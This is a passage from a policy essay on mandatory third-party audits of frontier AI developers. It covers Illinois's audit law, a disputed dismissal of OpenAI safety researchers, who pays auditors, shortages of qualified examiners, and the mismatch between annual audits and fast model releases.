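But OpenAI wrote the tests and set the pass mark. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and the public can't easily tell whether the new model behaved better or OpenAI made the tests easier. An auditor could find out by comparing the two models' test records. This simple compliance check would be much more useful than reading the company's description of its safety culture.

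In the second episode, OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with the outside evaluator METR, and that talking to METR was his job. The three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

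The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company may reasonably punish an employee who mishandles secrets, even if the person who receives them is a trusted evaluator. But audits will be less effective if employees conclude that a careless message to an outsider could get them fired, because auditors often need someone inside the company to tell them which documents to demand.

Illinois's law only partly deals with this. It protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But the law doesn't list the outside auditor among the recipients, so an engineer who told the auditor about a danger would have to look for protection in another law.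 Legislators could fix this by adding auditors to the list.

### Who pays the auditors

An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Illinois prohibits companies from paying auditors more for a favorable result, but a company can still replace an auditor it finds too strict.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on this problem, from an experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the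 factories then polluted less. Repeating an AI auditor's work would be harder, because the quality of a safety test is harder to measure than smoke, but there is little reason to think that AI auditors would be less tempted to favor the companies that pay them.

ARI proposes similar remedies. Developers would pay into a fund, and the regulator would use it to pay the auditors. Auditors would have to rotate, and only a limited share of their revenue could come from one developer. The revenue limit is awkward in such a small market, because a specialist firm with only two clients gets at least half its revenue from one of them. A strict limit would favour large accounting firms with plenty of other business, which may know less about AI. ARI proposes adjusting the limit to the size of the market.

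### Few qualified people

ARI also says that no healthy market for this kind of auditing exists yet. It wants government examiners to do all the work at first, in teams modelled on the ones the Federal Reserve keeps at the largest banks. Private auditors would join once officials had certified enough of them as competent. The government would always do some examinations itself to check the private auditors' work.

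But governments recruit from the same small pool. Ziosi and colleagues say California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, and their list of contributors illustrates how few specialists there are. Since working on the report, one contributor has joined the California agency that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, has joined OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge, but they also make it hard to find an auditor who has never worked for a developer and doesn't hope to.

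Supporters of mandatory audits can reply that people won't train as auditors until the job exists. Illinois gave the market almost eighteen months to develop between the law's signing and the first audits. The companies in the White House Accord had about three months, with only four weeks left once they agreed on the deadline, so some will probably hire whichever auditors are available.

### Audits slower than releases

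Annual audits are also slow compared with AI development. Anthropic released or announced at least eight models between February and early October 2026, so a yearly report would mostly describe models that customers had stopped using. Illinois sets no deadline for finishing an audit. If a company hired its auditor in December 2028, the audit took three months, and the company used the full 30 days to publish, the public might not learn until April 2029 about a mistake made in January 2028.

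An audit can be useful even for a model that nobody foresaw, because auditors examine a company's habits, which last longer than its models. A company that kept no test records for one model probably kept none for the next, and fixing the habit helps with every later release. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the three state laws' focus on transparency on similar grounds, as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules.

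That reply doesn't help if the next model is the dangerous one. ARI would therefore have examiners work at critical points in a model's development instead of once a year, and let an incident report or a whistleblower trigger an extra examination. California's proposal to station auditors inside the companies would go further. Either approach would need many more auditors than yearly visits do, worsening the shortage.
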